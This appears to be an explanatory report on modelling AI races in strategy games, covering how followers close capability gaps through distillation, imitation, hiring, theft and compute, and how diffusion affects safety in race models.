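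| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student lost fewer than 5 percentage points on MATH but 22 on GPQA, so a benchmark that suits distillation can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is.

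A follower can surpass a particular teacher by learning from several, or by adding its own trial-and-error training afterwards. But the leaders' answers don't include solutions to problems their models can't solve, so the follower needs its own research to move past the frontier. The leader also keeps advancing while the follower collects answers and trains on them.

### How much distillation is worth

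Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of a leader's computing power could keep up by using it more efficiently. Some Chinese companies are in roughly that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. The evidence on savings is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. People who compared GPT-5 with the much smaller GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but probably doesn't remove it.

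A designer can turn that guess into a setting. Under Gan's assumption that four times the computing power doubles research speed, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power researches at 32% of the leader's speed. If distillation cuts the computing power it needs by a factor of four, the follower works as if it had 40% of the leader's computing power, and its speed rises to 63%. The follower's own research and distillation would then each supply about a third of the progress it needs to keep pace with the leader, and other channels would have to supply the rest. This probably overstates distillation's contribution, because it treats a saving on training runs as if it sped up every kind of research.

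### The dispute over China's progress

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the agencies write that the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, not merely a supplement.

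Billions of tokens are enough to matter, since DeepSeek needed about four billion to train its own student models. The agencies also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which scored about 5 points below Fable 5 on the ECI. However, part of their case is imprecise about timing. The advisory lists twelve American models as sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after V3 and R1 were first released, so their answers could only have gone into later updates.

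China's commerce ministry rejected the charge the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also threatens countermeasures if the US government acts against Chinese firms. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had made a similar defence in private talks in July, where they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

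For a game, the more useful disagreement is about how much distillation has contributed to China's catch-up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Anthropic had argued in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

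Everyone quoted here has a stake in the answer, so the spending figures that Epoch AI collected are better evidence. They show that MiniMax and Z.AI used much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which a company that mostly copied would have little reason to do. The evidence fits distillation being one large cause among several better than it being the main cause, but a designer can model either case. In the next table, channels other than distillation supply 30% of the follower's progress in the "one of several" case and 20% in the "main cause" case. Both followers start 7 points behind.

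| | One of several causes | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the follower's progress from distillation | 20% | 60% |
| Own research | 0.58 points a month | 0.23 points a month |
| Distillation's part of δ | 3.3% a month | 10% a month |
| Gap a year after the leader blocks half of distillation | 8.0 points | 9.7 points |
| Gap a year after the leader blocks all of it | 9.1 points | 13.9 points |

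If American companies blocked half of all distillation, the two theories' predictions would differ by less than 2 points on the ECI after a year. Individual ECI scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the real-world argument could easily continue through 2027. The American restrictions on computing power that took effect in November 2026 will make the effect of the defences even harder to isolate.

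### Defending against distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly change the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share their findings with other companies and cloud providers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October safeguards stop users from editing a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

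A little evidence suggests that such measures work. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, about a month late, before the new computing restrictions threatened to push the launch into 2027. One delayed model and one anonymous source can't establish the size of the effect, but they suggest that a defence should slow a follower by weeks or a few months in a turn rather than stop it.

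In the catch-up rule, distillation gets its own part of δ, and that part applies only to the distance between the follower and the best model it can query:

monthly gain from distillation = δ_d × (A − F), or zero if F is at least A

Here δ_d is the part of the diffusion rate due to distillation, A is the capability of the best model the follower can access, and F is the follower's build score. The follower can approach A through distillation but never pass it.

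A leader can also defend itself by keeping its strongest model internal. Suppose it used to release every model immediately and now lets its public model fall 3.5 points, or three months, behind its best. The steady gap rises from 7 points to 8.4 if distillation is one cause among several, and to 9.6 if it is the main one. The leader gives up three months of sales from each new model and gains between 1 and 2.25 months of extra lead.

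A describes the whole market, so if OpenAI blocks distillers and Anthropic, at the same level, doesn't, A stays where it was and OpenAI's spending achieves nothing. The facilitator should therefore either reduce δ_d only when every company near the frontier pays for defences, or lower A to the level of the best model that is still easy to distil. Either rule gives the players a reason to bargain over a joint defence, which is in effect what the agencies are asking American companies to organise.

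### What a rival learns by watching

A follower can learn a lot from a successful product without training a model on its outputs or breaking any law or contract. Suppose four approaches to a problem look equally promising, each takes three months to test, and only one works. A developer who tests them one at a time needs 7.5 months on average. A follower who knows which approach worked needs three. A follower who knows only that somebody has succeeded still has to search, but knowing this can justify paying four teams to test all the approaches at once, which also takes three months.

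Epoch AI calls the rush that follows a breakthrough a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others matched once one athlete had shown it was possible. One example followed AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. RoseTTAFold scored roughly 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and seems to have needed about half the computing power to train.

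Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. The essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If the rumour is true, rivals spent most of the time before their releases training models and preparing products, and very little working out the idea.

Even a follower that understands an advance immediately has to train a new model, which might take three months. The leader can also learn from its followers, especially those that publish their models and papers. For these two reasons, Epoch AI doubts that imitation makes up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power.

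In a game with a technology tree, the facilitator can reduce the research a technology requires by a fifth once another player has demonstrated it, or by three fifths if the follower also knows which approach worked. The larger reduction matches the saving in the example with four approaches, and the smaller one is a judgement. In a game with points, watching other players can account for about 2 percentage points of a monthly δ of 8.3%. A leader can prevent these gains only by keeping its success secret.

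### Hiring the leader's researchers

A researcher who changes employers brings methods, judgement about what is worth trying, and knowledge of what failed. In the example with four approaches, someone who remembers which one worked saves the new employer four and a half months on average. The researcher leaves behind the weights and the computing power, and does not learn what the old employer discovers later.

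AI companies constantly recruit from one another. In 2025 Meta hired many researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals for its new Superintelligence Labs. In January 2026 two founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a company started by former OpenAI employees, returned to OpenAI. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought it was too early to judge whether Meta's hiring had worked.

Hiring can help leaders as well as followers. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, but others leave poorer laboratories for ones that can pay more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after allowing for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A game that lets only followers poach would reverse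 the usual direction of movement, at least between China and the United States.

Intelligence Rising treats hiring as a transfer of strength. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that technology companies in the game often spend their actions on recruiting or poaching, and that players' gains go into a single research score covering researchers, data and computing power. This system is quick to run, and the facilitators did see top researchers gather at leading laboratories. But because the score combines all three resources, a team that poaches researchers also gains the equivalent of extra chips and data, and the score doesn't record what the recruits know about a rival's methods.

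That knowledge is probably worth more than the extra labor. If a follower enlarges its research staff by 5%, its own research speeds up by at most 5%, which adds at most 0.35 points over a year. If the same people bring one method worth 2 points, the value on the card for publishing a method, the follower gains almost six times as much. The delays on that card apply here too. The leader still knows the method, so its score doesn't fall, though it may progress a little more slowly until it replaces the people.

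A player who hires a second person from the same team shouldn't receive the same method again. The value of a hire also depends on when the person left the leader, because someone who left a year ago may know little that the follower hasn't since learned.

The leader can raise pay, or it can tell fewer employees about its most valuable methods. Secrecy inside a company also keeps useful ideas from its own researchers. A reasonable rule is that secrecy slows the leader's research by 5% and halves what a departing employee can take with them.

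### Stolen weights and stolen methods

Stolen weights work like an open release to a single player. The thief's use score jumps to the model's level, and its build score stays the same. The benefit lasts only until the thief's own models reach the level of the stolen one, which takes six months if the thief has a steady lag of six months.

A stolen method, by contrast, gives the thief no model to run on the first day but speeds up its development of later ones. If the method halves the computing power needed to train an equally good model, it in effect doubles the follower's computing power. Under Gan's assumption, that speeds up research by 41%, so the follower's own research rises from 0.58 to 0.82 points a month. The table shows the gap between the leader's best model and the best one the follower can run.

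| Months after the theft | Follower stole the weights | Follower stole the method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 7 points |
| 3 | 3.5 points | 6.4 points |
| 6 | 7 points | 5.9 points |
| 12 | 7 points | 5.2 points |

After about five months, the stolen method is worth more. A designer can end the extra speed after a year, since the follower would probably have learned the method by then anyway.

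The rules should make two exceptions for stolen weights. First, no company can block the thief from using them as a teacher, so A can't fall below the stolen model's level. Second, if the stolen model can do AI research, like the superhuman coder that China has stolen at the start of the AI Futures Project's exercise, running it should speed up the thief's research.

AI companies have lost both model weights and confidential information. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. A designer can't use cases like these to work out how often such losses happen, because a completely successful theft may never become public.

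### Theft in Intelligence Rising

Theft is far more visible in games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events across 43 games of Intelligence Rising. They give no count, and the finding is based on the recollections of three facilitators, who had written records for 17 of the games. Governments stole more often than companies. Players mostly used cyber operations, but some bribed a rival's employees.

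Late in a game, one alliance often led in AI research while the other led in "cyber power". The side with weaker research could then steal AI capabilities it hadn't built, sometimes even after its rivals had pooled their defences. Victims who had neglected security often found out at the end that they had lost their research lead.

A theft in the final turn could change the ending. Each team that reaches the most advanced AI in the game rolls separately to find out whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system usually spoils the outcome for everyone. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that every system was safe would be 70% with one developer and 49% after a successful theft. After some of these thefts the two sides attacked each other, after others they negotiated, and sometimes nobody reacted and both sides rolled.

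Part of this drama comes from the game's schedule. A player who steals a model in the last turn gets a current one, and the victim has no turn left to respond or move ahead. In a two-year round, a model stolen at the beginning would be long out of date by the end. A designer can reduce this effect by hiding which turn is last and by making thieves wait a month or two before using a stolen model.

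How often theft succeeds has to be a judgement. These values suit a six-month turn in which a capable state tries once:

| Leader's security | Chance that a theft succeeds | Chance of at least one success in four turns | Cost to the leader's research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 2 | 94% | None |
| Strong | 1 in 3 | 80% | 5% |
| Very strong | 1 in 6 | 52% | 10% |

The 10% loss that comes with very strong security matters as much as the odds. It shrinks the leader's steady gap from 7 points to 5.6, so the leader gives up more than a month of its lead to protect the rest. Players who expect few attempts may reasonably decline that trade.

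### Entering the channels in the catch-up rule

Each channel changes a different part of the rule, and the facilitator needs to know which. The sizes here belong to the middle settings.

| Channel | Entry in the rule | Size | When the gain ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Part of δ, applied to the best model within reach | 3.3% a month | The follower draws level with that model, or the leaders block access |
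| Watching products | Part of δ, or a cheaper technology | 2% a month, or a fifth off the cost | The leader hides its successes |
| Hired researchers | A jump in the build score and slightly faster own research | Up to 2 points, and up to 5% | Each method counts once |
| Stolen weights | A jump in the use score | Up to the stolen model's level | The follower's own models catch up with it |
| Stolen method | Faster own research | Up to 41% | After about a year |

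The remaining 3% of δ comes from publication and from small leaks that happen without any player's action. The facilitator shouldn't also roll dice for those leaks, because the follower would then gain from them twice.

Suppose the leader starts a six-month turn at 160 points and the follower at 153. The follower steals the leader's current model on the first day. The leaders, acting together, block half of all distillation, and the follower hires people whose knowledge adds 2 points in the third month. By the end of the turn, the leader reaches 167 points and the follower's own best model reaches 161.1, compared with 159.4 if it had hired nobody. The stolen 160-point model is the best model the follower can run for about five months, until its own model surpasses it.

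## Deciding what keeps a lead from closing

In the worked example with constant speeds, the gap settles at (g − r)/δ, where g is the leader's speed, r is the follower's own research speed and δ is the diffusion rate. Opening another channel raises δ and narrows the gap. But a lead can stay wide even with every channel open if the follower lacks the chips or skill to use what it receives, if it can't see the leader's best work, or if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research. A designer should model these causes separately because players counter them with different actions.

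### Computing power

Methods and weights are of little use to a follower without enough chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the shortage at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They examined the cooling units on satellite images to work out how much power the buildings can use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips are inside. Their estimate is about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

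The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or from 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Under Gan's assumption about computing power, a developer with 7% as much as the leader researches at 26% of the leader's speed. At the ends of the interval, the speed is 18% and 35% of the leader's.

The gap between the two sites doesn't represent the gap between the two countries. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, a wider gap than the one between the sites. But Chinese companies also rent foreign chips. ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, cites a South China Morning Post report that China's remote access to foreign data centres is equivalent to about 1 million H100s this year, or twelve Horingers, and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast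 already looks doubtful. In November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation at the same time. A player's resource sheet should therefore list owned and rented chips separately, because another player can cut off the rented ones.

Chinese chip production is unlikely to end the shortage within a game set in the next two years. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

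Computing power affects both the follower's own research, r, and its gains from diffusion, because running experiments and testing borrowed methods both take chips. A multiplier a, for the follower's capacity to absorb, can represent the effect on diffusion if diffusion closes a × δ of the gap each month. If the diffusion rate δ is fitted to the measured lag, it already reflects the follower's present chip shortage, so a should start at 1 and change only when the follower's situation does.

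Suppose new export controls halve the follower's computing power in the worked example. Its own research, r, falls from 1.2 points a month to 0.85, and the steady gap rises from 8 points to 11.5. If a also falls in the same proportion, to 0.71, the steady gap rises to about 16. Changing only r would therefore miss more than half of the increase in the gap.

Computing power also limits how many copies of a model a player can run. If the leader runs 14,000 copies, a rival that stole the model and has 7% of the leader's chips can run about 1,000. Computing power should therefore determine how many tasks a player can attempt in a turn.

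### Models that stay inside the company

Keeping a model internal protects it from distillation and imitation, but outsiders know little about how far companies' internal models are ahead of their released ones.

The nearest thing to a measurement is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. According to a machine-written summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by 19 May. Publicly documented models thus caught up with the internal ones within two to three months. Customers may have waited longer, since a company can document a model before selling it. Staff have a further head start before any announcement.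 For Mythos Preview it was at least six weeks, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

The gap had probably grown by November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who describe unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. They also report a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The sources don't measure the gap in points or months. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has paused some launches.

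Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to keep growing. Releasing a model requires misuse filters, user interfaces, legal work and extra training for everyday tasks, which takes effort away from building the next model. Each release that threatens more jobs could also provoke the government. Patel thinks a company close to superintelligence would care less about present sales. That may be true near the end of a race, but until then a game should reduce the leader's income when it withholds a model.

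Suppose the leader's best model is H points ahead of the best public one. If δ_v is the part of the diffusion rate that depends on querying or watching the leader's products, then

steady gap = (g − r + δ_v H)/δ

as long as the follower is still below the public model. In the middle settings for China and the United States, distillation and watching products account for 5.3 of the 8.3 percentage points in δ. Each hidden point therefore adds 0.64 points to the steady gap. Hiding three months of progress, or 3.5 points, raises it from 7 points to 9.2, compared with 8.4 if secrecy hampers only distillation.

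If every company at the frontier permanently stopped releasing models, the follower would reach the last public model after about seven months and could then learn nothing more from it. The gap would be 9.8 points after one year and 12.7 after two. It would eventually level off at about 19 because theft, hiring and small leaks would continue.

Reasonable low, middle and high values for the hidden distance are one, three and six months. METR's finding roughly supports three months, and six is a guess at what Mills's sources mean by "far more powerful". *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that hidden progress can also undermine agreements to slow down, because a longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

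### AI that speeds up AI research

Three months of hidden progress are worth 3.5 points to a leader gaining 14 points a year, or 7 points if the leader has doubled its speed. At least one company may already have doubled its speed. METR estimated in November that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

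The estimate is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) takes METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

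If g doubles to 4 in the worked example while the follower's research stays at 1.2, the steady gap becomes (4 − 1.2)/0.1 = 28 points, or seven months at 4 points a month. If the follower's research also doubles, to 2.4, the steady gap becomes 16 points, which is twice the original gap in points but still four months.

The gap takes more than a year to get there, and the calendar lag misleads on the way:

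| Months after the leader doubles its speed | Gap and lag if the follower's research stays at 1.2 | Gap and lag if the follower's research doubles at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 points, 4.0 months | 8 points, 4.0 months |
| 3 | 13 points, 3.6 months | 10 points, 2.5 months |
| 6 | 17 points, 4.3 months | 12 points, 2.9 months |
| 12 | 22 points, 5.5 months | 14 points, 3.4 months |
| Eventually | 28 points, 7.0 months | 16 points, 4.0 months |

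The follower's lag in months falls at first only because the leader is moving faster, and the gap in points is growing. Players who hear that the lag has fallen from four months to two and a half will think the follower is catching up, so the facilitator should announce the gap in points during an acceleration.

The steady gap depends heavily on which speedup in METR's range is used. With the follower's research fixed, the gap is 14 points if the leader works at 1.3 times its old speed and 48 points if it works at three times its old speed. A designer should run the game with at least two values from the range.

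The designer can set when the follower speeds up by tying the boost to a capability level. Any developer doubles its research speed once its best model passes that level. In the worked example, the follower reaches it about three and a half months after the leader, when the gap is 14 points, and the gap then levels off at 16. But a follower with few chips can't run many automated researchers, so it should get a smaller boost. If its research speed rises by only half, to 1.8 points a month, the gap levels off at 22 points.

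Players may also want to slow this process, and similar-sounding measures have very different effects. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

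Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company's other research continues. A waiting period before a new model can help develop the next one has a much larger effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait as an experiment. In Lifland's model, keeping that wait throughout the acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by about two months, under the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement.

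These are one group's modelling results, but they suggest it would be a mistake to freeze the leader's score for six weeks when it postpones a training run. At 14 points a year, the freeze would set the leader back 1.6 points, more than ten times the 0.1 points that Lifland's estimate implies. A waiting period should instead postpone the date on which the leader's research speeds up. Patel would go further and require a company to release a model publicly for 90 days before using it to build its successor. In the game, that policy would also give rivals a chance to distill the model during the wait.

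### Know-how

Two followers with the same chips and papers can still progress at different speeds. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that firms build much of it through their own research.

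For an AI developer, much of this knowledge is unwritten, such as how to tell a harmless irregularity in a training run from an early sign of failure, or how to keep thousands of chips working together. China's move to domestic chips gives some idea of how much this knowledge matters. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Using Huawei's chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. DeepSeek already knew how to train strong models, so the delay wasn't for lack of a training recipe. But we can't tell from this case how much of the delay came from the chips' own weaknesses and how much from the engineers' inexperience with them.

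The multiplier a can reflect both skill and computing power. The facilitator rates the follower on each and sets a to the lower rating. If its skill is 0.9 and its computing power is 0.5, hiring engineers won't help until it gets more chips. Skill should also change slowly, perhaps by 0.1 a turn, which addresses Nelson and Phelps's objection to models in which more education helps immediately.

Cohen and Levinthal's argument matters most when a follower tries to save money by copying. If the follower in the worked example halves its own research to 0.6 points a month, the steady gap rises from 8 points to 14. If its skill then declines to 0.75 for lack of practice, the gap rises to almost 19. Without this link between r and a, the game understates how far a follower falls behind when it depends on the leader.

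Strong open-weight models may weaken the barrier, because a follower can use them for some of the debugging that used to require experienced engineers. Nobody appears to have measured how much this helps. A designer who thinks it helps a lot can let skill rise with the use score.

### Whether the gap shrinks depends on the metric

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask whether the gap between expensive and cheap models will shrink or widen. They compare a frontier developer whose training spending grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms help both, so even the fixed budget buys more effective computing power every year, but the frontier developer's effective computing power still grows faster.

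If P(C) is the performance that a developer gets from effective computing power C, and this power grows each year by a factor of f at the frontier and m on the fixed budget, the difference after t years is

P(fᵗC₀) − P(mᵗC₀), with f > m > 1

The paper calls a metric "meek" if this difference eventually shrinks to zero for any such f and m, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every metric with a maximum is meek, because both developers approach it. A metric with no maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly. If performance rises with log C, the difference is proportional to t × log(f/m) and grows forever.

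The same two models can converge on one metric and diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and a model has a small chance of failing each one. These numbers are illustrative:

| | Chance of failing a step | Success on a 10-step task | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader now | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Follower now | 2% | 82% | 34 steps |
| Leader later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |
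| Follower later | 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |

The follower's deficit on the 10-step task shrinks from 9 percentage points to 1, while the leader's advantage in task length grows from twofold to tenfold. A programmer who checks the model's work every few steps would soon stop caring which model it was, but the difference would matter increasingly to one who wants to hand over a whole project.

Fogelson and colleagues cite work on an index built by the same method as the ECI. Scores on that index rise roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so a follower with a constant share of the leader's computing power stays a constant number of points behind, other things being equal, and one with a shrinking share falls further behind. The Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, is largely an average of scores that have a maximum. This difference may partly explain why scaling01's trend lines close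 faster on that index than on the ECI. It can't explain why they cross, since a maximum brings two lines together without putting the follower ahead.

The theorems describe the long run, and a game rarely lasts that long. Even on a metric with a maximum, the gap widens before it narrows. The paper also assumes that improvements in chips and algorithms reach everyone. If leading companies keep theirs secret, or develop improvements that work only with their own hardware and software, cheap models catch up more slowly. On a meek metric they still catch up eventually, provided that some shared progress continues.

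A game can keep one capability score per player and use the formula behind the ECI to turn it into a chance of success at a task with a fixed difficulty D, such as reproducing a known software vulnerability. With a slope of 0.2 and D = 150, a leader at 158 succeeds 83% of the time and a follower at 150 succeeds 50% of the time. If both gain 24 points over the next year, the leader succeeds 99.8% of the time and the follower 99.2%, so the 8-point gap between them hardly matters for that task.

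For a contest, such as one player's attack against another's active defence, the facilitator replaces D with the opponent's score. The leader then wins 83% of the time in both years. Export controls only delay a rival's ability to do a fixed task, but they can give the leader a lasting advantage in contests.

### Which factor blocks which channel

A leader that speeds up its own research makes whatever a follower copies go out of date sooner, but it doesn't block any channel. The other three factors affect some channels more than others. In the last row, A is the capability of the best model that the follower can query.

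| Channel | Follower has too few chips | Leader keeps its best model internal | Follower lacks know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Weakens | Blocks only if the leader also stops publishing | Weakens strongly |
| Open-weight releases | Fewer copies | Blocks | Little effect |
| Distillation | Weakens slightly | Blocks above the best public model | Weakens slightly |
| Watching products | Weakens | Blocks | Weakens |
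| Hired researchers | Weakens | No effect | Little effect, since they bring know-how |
| Stolen weights | Fewer copies | No effect | Little effect |
| Stolen methods | Weakens | No effect | Weakens |
| **Change to the rule** | Lower r and a, fewer tasks per turn | Lower A | Lower a |

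## Foreseeing how the diffusion rate changes racing

The catch-up rule calculates the capability gap from players' choices, but players also consider the rule when they choose. Raising the diffusion rate, δ, therefore pushes them in two opposite directions. A company that expects rivals to copy its next model within two months has less to gain from rushing than one that expects to stay ahead for a year, but it also has less time to stop and test the model before they catch up.

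### What faster diffusion does to a lead

Suppose the leader in the worked example with constant speeds skips some safety tests and gains an extra 3 points. Diffusion then closes a share δ of that extra lead every month. The table also shows how long the leader could stop before the follower caught up, and what happens if capability above some level is dangerous. The last column assumes that there are four identical followers and that each developer above the dangerous level has a 1% chance each month of causing a serious accident.

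| Diffusion rate | Extra lead left after a year | How long the leader can stop | When followers reach the dangerous level | Chance of an accident in the leader's first year above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a month | 1.6 points | 10.2 months | After 8 months | 25% |
| 10% a month | 0.9 points | 5.1 months | After 4 months | 36% |
| 20% a month | 0.3 points | 2.6 months | After 2 months | 41% |

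Faster diffusion makes the shortcut less attractive, but it also leaves the leader less room to be careful and brings more developers to the dangerous level sooner. We can't tell from this arithmetic which effect is larger, because it holds the accident rate fixed, and the rate would fall if players stopped taking shortcuts that gained them little. Predicting that change requires a model in which players choose how careful to be.

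### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI, which several later papers extend. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so a team can raise its score by skipping precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

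A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. Its value to the losers depends on "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the result for teams that know one another's capabilities:

winner's safety = capability gap / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

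where the gap is between the best team and the second best. The reason lies in the runner-up's choice. Suppose the gap is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, so the leader sets its safety at 0.5. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.1, and a win that is 90% likely to end in disaster is worth 0.1. If it accepts defeat, it has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.2, which is also worth 0.1. If the leader took any more precautions, the runner-up would do better by racing past it.

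To apply this to a game, the designer has to divide the gap by the number of points the leader loses by taking full precautions. If that loss is 14 points, a 7-point gap counts as 0.5. With enmity at 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.625 and the risk of disaster is 37.5%. If faster diffusion halves the gap and changes nothing else, the risk rises to 69%.

But faster diffusion may also make losing less painful, because the loser soon has much of what the winner has. If it halves both enmity and the gap, their ratio stays the same and so does the risk. This extends the original model, which has no diffusion. The designer has to decide what the first advanced AI does for its owner. If it is a better product, enmity should fall as δ rises. If it lets its owner stop everyone else, later copying is worth nothing, and faster diffusion only makes the race closer. A game that ends as soon as one player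 reaches the top of the technology tree makes the second assumption, perhaps unintentionally.

Players can also lower enmity by agreement. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by every company to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If companies pledge half and regard the donated money as only 20% as bad as a disaster, enmity effectively falls from 0.8 to 0.44. In the closer race above, this lowers the risk of disaster from 69% to 44% without changing anyone's capabilities.

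### What players know about one another

The model has three states of knowledge. Teams may know nobody's capability, not even their own. They may know only their own, or they may know everyone's. Solving it for two teams, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, gives these average risks:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster if enmity is 1 | Risk of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
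| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

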